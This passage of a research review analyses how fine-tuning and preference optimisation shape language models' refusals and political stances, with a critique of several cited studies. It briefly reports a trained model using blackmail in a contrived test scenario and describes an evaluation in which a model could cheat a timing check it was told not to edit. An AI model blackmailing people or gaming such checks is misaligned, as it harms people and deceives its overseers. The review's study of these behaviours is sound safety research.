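where y_<t is the answer before that position and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For example, suppose the aligned model starts with "I" 96 percent of the time and the base model 10 percent. Counting only "I" against everything else, the divergence is about 2.05. If the two models later give some token 60 and 55 percent, it is about 0.005.

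The researchers computed this divergence on harmful answers that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards had given to the 330 instructions. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. A model whose safety depends so heavily on its opening words is less robust, because its training gives it little protection once an answer has begun differently.

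Qi and colleagues conclude that most of alignment's KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens, but the curve doesn't quite measure that. The total divergence between two models is the sum of the per-token values along answers the aligned model itself would give. The curve uses harmful answers, which an aligned model seldom gives, so it shows how the model would continue text it normally avoids. It also reflects the combined effect of SFT and preference training.

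### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the answers used in training. People who write example answers for SFT don't start by giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model itself produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

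Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Formally, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token in the text a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

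The model learns little from such predictable tokens. When SFT raises a token's log-probability, the upward push on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The push is 0.9 for a token at 10 percent and 0.01 for one at 99 percent. DPO uses the same token-level terms, so confident predictions also contribute little to its updates. These predictions also change little when the weights change.

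Lyu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, SFT and DPO both leave the later predictions close to the base model's. The proof also requires that the scores don't respond too sharply to changes in the weights, that gradients stay bounded, and that the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. It assumes that training succeeds at the early positions.

Lyu and colleagues tested the main assumption on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions, then leveled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They consider this high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

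The difference matters, though, because a token with probability 0.5 still gets more than half the push of one with probability 0.1. Refusals can also be long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that has 325 tokens. The pushes on five opening tokens with probability 0.1 would add up to 4.5, while those on 300 later tokens with probability 0.5 would add up to 150. Pushes in different contexts needn't reinforce one another, so these sums don't refute the explanation, but the measured probabilities support the direction of the effect it proposes much better than the size.

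Bach and colleagues have a rival explanation based on token position. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signals from many parts of the answer, while the signal for a late token passes through a longer context and weakens. As further evidence, they list the tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned one, which are mostly punctuation and formatting. This list is weak evidence of unfinished training because probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability, and punctuation is common in any text. One of their analyses also pairs the Llama 3.1 base model with an assistant from the earlier Llama 3 release.

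The two explanations make different predictions about a late token that the model doesn't expect. Training should have a strong effect there if predictability is what matters, but a weak one if position is.

### Training that reaches later tokens

Qi and colleagues designed an experiment as a remedy, but it also bears on this question. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came at once in half of the training examples and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest. To preserve the model's normal behavior, they also included harmless instructions with its own earlier answers.

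After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to teach the model to change direction late in an answer, which fits the explanation based on predictability better than the one based on position.

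Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model to resume refusing after unsafe text at varying points in an answer. It then did so in at least 94 percent of these tests, compared with less than a quarter after further training on ordinary refusals. A test was a success if any stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so the results don't show whether the whole answer was harmless.

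Both experiments used SFT. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, deepened the effect with DPO instead, without changing the pairs or the form of the loss. They sorted the pairs by how closely the model's own answer resembled the safe one, trained in three stages from easy to hard, and made the current model the new reference after each stage. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had lost their built-in refusals.

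On 200 unsafe answers, they measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. A drop of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO barely affects later tokens. The staged version had a stronger effect at nearly every position, and its total drop was about three times that of standard DPO. Because the ratio at positions 20 to 100 was similar, the staged version seems to have strengthened the effect across the whole answer more than it shifted it toward later tokens.

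The form of the answer also affects where training changes a model's output. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment before it commits to a decision. The trained and untrained models diverge across that assessment, most strongly near the decision and less after it. The concentration of changes in the first words of an answer therefore depends on the data, the objective and the training schedule, and is not a fixed limit on what preference optimization can change.

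### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Most of the experiments so far are on models learning to refuse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to two finished assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, solely to make them refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of these requests before the training.

Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a training set drawn from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A second model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one.

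After DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training. A later section describes a rise in harmful compliance in Olmo after preference training.

Because the two assistants were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts, so DPO was mostly training the assistants to prefer one refusal to another. As the first section explained, the DPO loss can fall while both answers lose probability, which must then go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the probability of the chosen answers "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

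They also produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each model had to agree or disagree with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of forms of "Yes" rose. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.96 to 0.27, but most of the lost probability went to "Yes" with a space in front.

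### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

In the output layer described earlier, a token's score is the product of its own vector, W_token, and the context vector h. To widen the margin, DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token.

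As a made-up one-dimensional example, suppose the tokens lie on a line from denial to affirmation, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so DPO moves h toward affirmation. Moving h by 1 changes each token's score by that token's value.

| Token | Place on the line | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 0.850 | 0.235 |
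| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.050 | 0.755 |

"No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 23 times as likely, so the training objective has improved, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the vectors, but Razin and colleagues derive the same two causes for the general case: the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, and other tokens lie in the direction of the difference between those vectors.

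For answers of many tokens, the context vectors matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the context vectors h over all positions of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The similarity measure is then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity", and a higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each context vector freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the score's usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are.

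The score predicted well how much probability the chosen answers would lose in training. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at five levels of the score, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the low-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss. Evidently, two answers can be worded differently and still have similar representations in the model.

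In the refusal experiment, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered refusal rates. When training used only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, refusal rates rose as intended. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

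Matched pairs, in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe, are common in public safety data. Kumar and colleagues used another model as the judge and found that 82.2 percent of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, because "chosen" there only means the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe. A developer who used either dataset without filtering it would often be training on matched pairs.

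### A wide margin and the wrong behavior

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured where the lost probability goes in Pythia-410M, a small model that had already had SFT. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90, of rejected answers by 26.35, and of unrelated answers by 27.55. The outputs that were already most likely became more likely. The researchers argue that lowering the probability of an already very unlikely answer mainly shifts probability to the model's most likely outputs.

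The remedy is to push a rejected answer down less once its probability is very low. With this change, the chosen answers gained about 1.2 instead of losing 11.90, although their margin over the rejected answers grew by only 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45.

A wide margin may also change nothing a user would notice. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters that complied with nearly every harmful request after SFT. In one attempt to fix an earlier version, they applied DPO to pairs that each contained a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer. The model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, and the chosen refusals became more likely. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

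Menezes and colleagues point out that DPO's training metrics compare two given texts, whereas behavior depends on the first token the model generates on its own. A refusal that starts out extremely unlikely can become thousands of times more likely and still never appear. After DPO failed, SFT on refusals succeeded, and the final model refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful test requests.

### Is a refusal habit a value?

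This report counts a refusal as a decision, not as style, so a change in refusal rates is a change in an expressed value. The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is therefore direct evidence that preference optimization can change the expressed values of an already-aligned model. It also suggests that such changes are hard to predict from the data. The model moved toward compliance even though most of the pairs had no value gap on whether to refuse, and where there was a gap, it favored refusing.

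It is less clear whether the habit reflects a concern about harm. A model with such a concern should distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and refusal training doesn't guarantee that. In an early round of SFT, Menezes and colleagues trained a model that refused all 16 harmful test requests but also 17 of 34 harmless ones. General instructions made up only about a tenth of its training mix. After they added more helpful examples and raised the share of general instructions to about half, the model refused only 4 of 34 harmless requests. These tests are small, but they suggest that the first model had learned to refuse anything that sounded sensitive.

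Evidence on transfer gives more support to the idea that the model learned a value. Kumar and colleagues grouped their test requests by type of harm and looked at the types that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts. On these, the harmful response rate was 29.7 percent with standard DPO and 7.5 percent with the staged version. On requests about malware and cyberattacks, which were 2.1 percent of the training prompts, the rates were 24.2 and 3.8 percent. Memorizing refusals for familiar topics would probably not have produced this improvement, although all the requests were alike in being recognizably harmful.

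Evidence from models' internal representations suggests that they recognize harm better than they act on it. According to Lyu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it separately, at different positions in the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the harmfulness signal grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. Researchers can read this signal much more clearly from inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn than from the words of the answer.

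On this evidence, a shallowly aligned model can represent an answer as harmful and still keep writing it. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a representation, meaning that the representation helps determine the output. The representation of harm meets this requirement mainly at the start of an answer. Training a model to resume refusing partway through may extend that use to the rest of the answer, or it may only teach the model to produce refusal phrases in more places. Testing whether the representation of harm predicts when such a model resumes refusing would help distinguish these two possibilities.

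## Stances on political topics before and after preference training

Refusals are a narrow test of a model's values, because developers largely agree on how it should answer a request for malware but not on which side, if any, it should take on immigration or abortion. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four models on such topics through SFT and then preference training. They compared each preference-trained model with the SFT model it started from, so their results isolate the effect of preference training, which the token-shift studies combined with the effect of SFT.

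The paper concludes that SFT largely sets a model's stances and that preference training on common datasets rarely changes them. It adds that preference training can change them a great deal when the two answers in each pair take opposite sides. The evidence that opposing answers have this effect is strong, but "rarely" is less consistent with the paper's own numbers.

### From answers to stances

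The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn statements into questions, grouped the questions by meaning, and kept 11 topics on which people hold conflicting values, including immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty. After removing factual questions, they drew 50 from each topic, 550 in all.

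At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times, in up to 256 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. For example, answering "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration. The researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to each label over all the answers on a topic. A model's value on immigration is three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.40 for support, 0.55 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose.

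Two measures describe how these numbers change between checkpoints:

- **Drift magnitude** is a stance's share at the later checkpoint minus its share at the earlier one. It can be negative, and the magnitudes for the three stances add up to zero.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the training steps that passes before a share comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

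Drift time is not very informative when a stance barely changes, because the stance is already close to its maximum or minimum when training starts. Bhatia and colleagues take low drift times in preference training as a sign that any change happens early, but little or no change could also produce them.

They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 25,000 answers. Gemini gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93 percent of cases. This shows that the two judges interpret the question similarly, but the question may not make sense for every topic. For instance, the judge had to decide whether some answers support "racism" and whether others support "family and relationship values". After SFT on a general instruction dataset, measured support for racism rose by 0.13 in the smaller Llama model. The judge may have labeled answers as supportive because they treat racism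 as a serious problem. Abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty have clearer sides, so their results are easier to trust.

### What SFT did first

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four base models on one of two datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between users and a chatbot. Alpaca has about 47,000 synthetic examples of everyday tasks.

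SFT on WildChat and Alpaca changed the models' stances, although neither dataset was designed to teach political views. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's neutral share by 0.38, while support fell by 0.12 and opposition by 0.26. On abortion, the neutral share rose by 0.73. SFT on Alpaca left neutrality on immigration almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72.3 percent of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

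In one published example, the smaller Qwen base model answered no when asked whether to stop immigration, and praised the diversity and skills that immigrants bring. After SFT on WildChat, it replied that it had no personal opinions and gave arguments on both sides, which counts here as a change of position.

The drift time for neutrality on immigration was 0.09, so the shift took place within the first tenth of training. The researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps, so they could not have observed the shift any earlier. By that first checkpoint, the model had seen 64,000 examples (128 per step), and the shift may have needed all of them or only a small part.

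### Preference training on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on preference pairs with three methods. One was DPO. Another was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. The third, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) × log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) × log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length gives the average log-probability per token, so an answer doesn't score worse merely for being long. γ is a target for how far the chosen answer should be ahead.

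The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Each dataset supplied about 61,000 pairs. The smaller Llama's stances on abortion stayed close to where SFT had left them under all three methods, though DPO moved them slightly more than the other two. Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall result as "minimal to no value drift".

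The description of preference training's effect as minimal doesn't fit all of the paper's results, because some of the changes were similar in size to those from SFT, which is said to set values "strongly". On climate action, SimPO changed the share of supporting answers by 0.27, and PPO changed it by 0.20. The largest change that SFT on WildChat made to any stance on climate was between 0.14 and 0.29, depending on the model.

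Chance is an unlikely explanation. Each share is an average over 250 answers, so random variation in the answers should rarely move the difference between two checkpoints by more than about 0.09. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be larger. Still, preference training on ordinary data seems to have left most of the measured stances roughly in place and moved a few substantially.

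Some of the measured drift may also be a change in style more than in position. In one published example, the larger Llama model is asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities. After SFT on WildChat, it says that it has no personal opinions, then states that schools have a responsibility to teach the subject. After PPO on a different set of pairs, it begins "Yes, it is okay" and makes much the same case. Although both answers support teaching the subject, a judge could easily call the first neutral and the second supportive, and so count the dropped disclaimer as a change in values.

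### Pairs with opposite stances

Preference training might leave a model's stances unchanged because the methods can't change them or because the chosen and rejected answers in the training data express similar stances. Bhatia and colleagues favor the second explanation, a low "value gap". They estimated the stances in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found that chosen and rejected answers differed little in stance. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style, so a model trained on them with DPO could learn little about stances.

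To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap in stance between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once with instructions to show strong support for a given value and once with instructions to show strong opposition. In one version of the dataset the supporting answers were chosen and the opposing ones rejected, and in the other the labels were reversed. Since the same model wrote both answers under nearly the same instructions, they should differ much less in style than in stance.

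For the smaller Llama trained on WildChat, the three methods shifted stances on immigration by very different amounts. PPO left support unchanged when the supporting answers were chosen, and it raised opposition by only 0.08 when the opposing ones were. Under the same two conditions, SimPO raised support by 0.15 and opposition by 0.02, while DPO raised support by 0.53 and opposition by 0.46.

The table shows how far DPO moved the two smaller models toward the chosen stance, after SFT on WildChat. The averages include the unlisted topics.

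| Topic | Llama: support, when chosen | Llama: opposition, when chosen | Qwen: support, when chosen | Qwen: opposition, when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |
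| Average of 11 topics | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |

The abortion results for Llama are the clearest evidence so far that preference optimization can reverse the expressed values of an SFT model. The share of answers opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so at most a tenth opposed it before training and at least nine-tenths did afterwards. The same starting model, trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, came to support abortion almost as consistently. The training prompts also differed from the test questions, so the model had learned more than fixed replies to particular questions. Some training prompts asked only for information, such as what the main debates over reproductive rights are, while many test questions asked directly for an opinion.

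The change didn't require broad damage to the model's abilities. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.73 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before any of this training, and the SFT and preference-trained versions scored between about 0.67 and 0.71.

These results show that the data matter, but they don't quite isolate the effect of the value gap. The synthetic pairs all concern the tested topics, while the ordinary datasets also cover everyday advice, factual questions and much else. Training on the synthetic pairs might change a model's stance on immigration more just because more of that training is about immigration. A cleaner control would use the same 9,453 prompts with pairs of responses that take the same stance but differ in style. Still, the synthetic dataset was less than a sixth the size of either ordinary one, so the total amount of training can't explain its stronger effect.

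The experiment tests transfer only between questions on the same topic, and it doesn't test whether the new stances hold up in an argument.

The vaguer topics again produced odd results. The "opposing" answers about family defended traditional family structures. After DPO trained Llama to prefer these answers, its measured opposition to "family and relationship values" rose by 0.20, but its measured support also rose by 0.18. Defending the traditional family is, in one sense, supporting family values, so the judge's question probably didn't match the stance in the training data.

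### The figure of 0.46

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already holds but only partly moves a model toward a stance it rarely takes. Their main example is immigration, where they give figures of 0.53 for training toward support and 0.46 for training toward opposition. The text labels both figures as support, but the full results in the appendix show that training toward opposition raised opposition by 0.46 and lowered support by 0.06.

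By the paper's own definition, the two figures are changes in share, although the wording around them also suggests final shares, with support rising "to" 0.53 and the other run "reaching" 0.46. This makes the second result stronger than it sounds. Support rose by 0.53 in one run, so it started at 0.47 or less. In the other run it fell by 0.06, to 0.41 at most, while opposition rose by 0.46 and so ended at 0.46 or more. Opposition had therefore overtaken support, although neutral answers may still have been more common than either.

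Across the full set of topics, Llama shows little of the supposed asymmetry between support and opposition. Its average rise was slightly larger for opposition than for support, and opposition to abortion went from rare to nearly universal. Qwen does show the asymmetry, with support rising about twice as much as opposition on average. When DPO favored opposition on climate, Qwen's support fell by 0.37, while neutrality rose by 0.28 and opposition by only 0.08. Most of the share that support lost went to neutrality, which the training hadn't favored. This resembles the likelihood displacement in the previous section.

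### How the starting model could produce the asymmetry

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to DPO's reference model, arguing that the training signal is strongest when that model already gives the chosen answer a fairly high probability. But at the start of training every pair has a margin of zero, so the loss weights all pairs equally, however likely their chosen answers are.

A simpler account follows from the ideal solution in the first section, where the target is the reference distribution reweighted by reward. If a reward multiplies the odds of a stance by K, a stance with starting share p ends up with the share

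new share = K × p / (K × p + 1 − p)

Suppose that 40 percent of an SFT model's answers support immigration and 5 percent oppose it, and that preference training multiplies the odds of the chosen stance by 20. Training toward support then raises its share to 93 percent, a gain of 53 points, while training toward opposition raises its share to 51 percent, a gain of 46 points. The final shares differ widely even though the training is equally strong in both directions. The starting shares are invented, but they fit the changes Bhatia and colleagues report for Llama.

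On this account, DPO can make a rare stance common, but the odds of that stance have to grow more. Llama's opposition to abortion, for example, rose by 0.90, which requires its odds to have grown more than 300-fold. The death penalty results also fit, since opposition seems to have been the more common stance after SFT, and DPO raised it far more than it raised support in both models.

The asymmetry does not require a reference model, since it was even clearer with SimPO, whose loss contains none. In Llama, SimPO raised support by 0.17 on average when support was the chosen stance, but raised opposition by only 0.01 when opposition was chosen. The equation above gives a similar result for weak training. If K is 2 instead of 20, support rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and opposition only from 0.05 to 0.10.

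DPO uses the SFT checkpoint as both the initial weights and the frozen reference, while SimPO uses it only as the initial weights. SimPO's results suggest that much of the asymmetry comes from where training starts rather than from the reference term in the loss. The reference can still affect other outcomes. *Select Before Use* (2026) reports that choosing a better-suited reference model improved a standard measure of answer quality by up to 67.6 percent in relative terms, but that measure does not assess stances.

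### A reversed reading of β

Bhatia and colleagues write that larger values of β keep the model nearer the reference in PPO, which is the usual effect. For DPO they describe the opposite, with smaller values keeping the model nearer the reference and larger values allowing stronger updates. They add that runs with different values confirmed this.

But DPO and PPO have the same target distribution, so a smaller β should move the model further with either method.

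The experiments could still have turned out as the researchers say, because β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a small β makes each update smaller. A short run with a small β might therefore stop well before reaching its distant target. But Adam, the optimizer that Bhatia and colleagues name for SFT and PPO, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so this effect should be weak if they also used it for DPO. Either way, a small drift at low β would reflect unfinished training, not a stronger constraint to stay near the reference. Lowering β to preserve a model's values could have the opposite effect with longer training.

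### Comparing the three methods

The larger drift under DPO could come partly or mostly from larger updates, although Bhatia and colleagues present the differences between PPO, SimPO and DPO as properties of the algorithms. DPO's learning rate was 0.00001, 20 times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the learning rate. The researchers took these settings from earlier work that recommended them for each method, so the comparison is realistic for developers who follow standard recipes.

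They propose a different reason for SimPO's modest effect, which is that the training signal fades quickly once the chosen answer leads by the target margin γ. The formula gives this only limited support. The weight on a pair is σ(γ − d), where d is the chosen answer's lead. When d reaches γ, the weight is still 0.5, the same as every pair's weight at the start of DPO. The weight shrinks as d grows further, but DPO's weight also shrinks as its margin grows.

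Drift times also suggest that stances were still shifting when SimPO training ended. For the smaller Llama's support on immigration, the main text gives a drift time of 0.34, but the appendix gives 1.00 and lists 0.34 for PPO. A drift time of 1.00 means that support came close to its extreme only at the end of the run. Support for climate action and abortion also took 90 percent of the run to come that close. A longer run or a higher learning rate might well have moved these stances further.

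Whether PPO largely preserves the SFT model's values depends on the SFT data. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with preference data that favored opposing answers greatly increased opposition, by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on economic policy. Averaged over the 11 topics, opposition rose by 0.36 with PPO and 0.27 with DPO, even though PPO used a lower learning rate.

The appendix lists exactly the same Alpaca drift magnitudes for the smaller Llama and the smaller Qwen model, although their drift times differ. Two different models would almost certainly not match on every topic, stance and method, so one set is probably a copying error. The figures may still be correct for one of the models, in which case a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent PPO from changing a model's stances.

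### Gemini with SFT alone

Those experiments used small models and simple training recipes. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) makes a related comparison with two much larger commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability researchers applied SFT with Gemini's own data to the pretrained-only version of each model. They then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

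They used five kinds of evaluation:

- ODCV, a published benchmark.
- Single-prompt alignment dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A model-based rater recorded how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being in an evaluation.
- Safety tests for unsafe responses to harmful requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones.
- A programming task in which the model could cheat. It had to speed up a solution, which a timing script that it was not allowed to edit would measure.
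- A random sample of 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of AI Studio. Automated raters looked for several behaviors in the model's answers and reasoning, though many of their detections were probably false alarms.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the evaluations, which the researchers hadn't expected. They infer that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. They warn against applying the finding to other model families and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

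The result agrees with the broad pattern in the stance experiments, but none of the five evaluations measures political stances. The dilemmas and safety tests do bear on values in the sense used here. The comparison covers all training after SFT, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO or any other single method. Similar overall rates also don't prove that later training changed nothing, because changes in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out.

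One reader of the post suggested that Google's later safety training may not be very effective. If so, it would have the same limitation as preference data with a low value gap. Training that rarely rewards safer behavior over less safe behavior will leave safety scores about where they were, even if the same method could have changed them with other data. The researchers are right to warn about other model families, because other developers may do much more of their safety training after SFT.

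### Where the SFT answers come from

Other readers asked what counts as SFT, particularly whether it includes training on answers from another trained model, since such answers can carry the effects of earlier training. The same group investigated this issue in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove a bad behavior from the model.

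Researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only the source of the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. These behaviors largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, so they must have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

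The researchers then looked at the 7 percent of prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to pass the behavior on. A third trait, negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model had written the answers, so not every trait is passed on this way. But the researchers point out that if developers can give one model a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, they can transfer it to later models more easily.

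A trait that a model picks up during SFT may have originated in the preference training of another model. This is possible for both SFT datasets in the stance experiments, because the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and those in Alpaca from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback. Bhatia and colleagues link the neutral stances that models learn from WildChat to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or stay neutral. If GPT-3.5 acquired that tendency through RLHF, the largest changes they attribute to SFT come partly from GPT-3.5's preference training.

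## How preference training changed Olmo's values, and which data did it

The stance experiments used simple recipes on small models, and Google DeepMind's comparison covered all the stages after SFT together. Olmo 3 allows a closer look at preference training as a developer practices it. Because every stage is public, researchers can compare the model just before and just after DPO, look for the preference pairs that caused a difference, and retrain with those pairs changed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports that researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used this openness to change one component at a time and check the result against the official checkpoints.

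DPO changed Olmo's expressed values mainly by making the model more willing to do what users asked, including things that SFT had taught it to refuse.

### Ranking 265 values at five checkpoints

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through five checkpoints: the base model and the model after each of four successive training stages. These stages were SFT on reasoning examples ("Think SFT"), further SFT for ordinary chat ("Instruct SFT"), DPO, and reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, the model answered 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two values from a set of 265. As a hypothetical example, a request for jokes to cheer up a depressed friend might require choosing between "playfulness and humor" and "mental health sensitivity."

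For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample answers, seven for each of the two values, ranging from strong opposition (0) to strong favor (6). A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples and scored it on both scales. The value with the higher score won the query.

The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the same model of preferences that underlies DPO, but with values as the contestants instead of answers. Each value v gets a score s_v such that

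P(value a beats value b) = σ(s_a − s_b)

The method comes from *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), which also adds a term for queries whose wording favors one of the two values. Each value appears in about 330 comparisons on average. Only differences between scores matter, so a value can rise in the ranking only if others fall.

The researchers compared the rankings at successive checkpoints with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The order changed considerably at Instruct SFT and again at DPO. It changed less at Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check.

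Values the researchers describe as safe, such as "age and developmental appropriateness" and "trauma responsiveness," rose during Instruct SFT, which included examples written specifically to teach safe behavior. These values fell during DPO, while "goal orientation," "luxury" and "sexual freedom and pleasure" rose. In Ai2's own tests of the larger Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the safety score also fell during DPO. Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 for the final model.

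### How refusals affect the ranking

Part of this change comes from how the test scores refusals. For many values, the sample answer that favors the value most strongly is a refusal. For instance, a model can score highest on "intellectual property rights" by declining the request. If DPO makes a model refuse less, its scores on all such values fall, even if it still gives each of them as much weight in the answers it does write.

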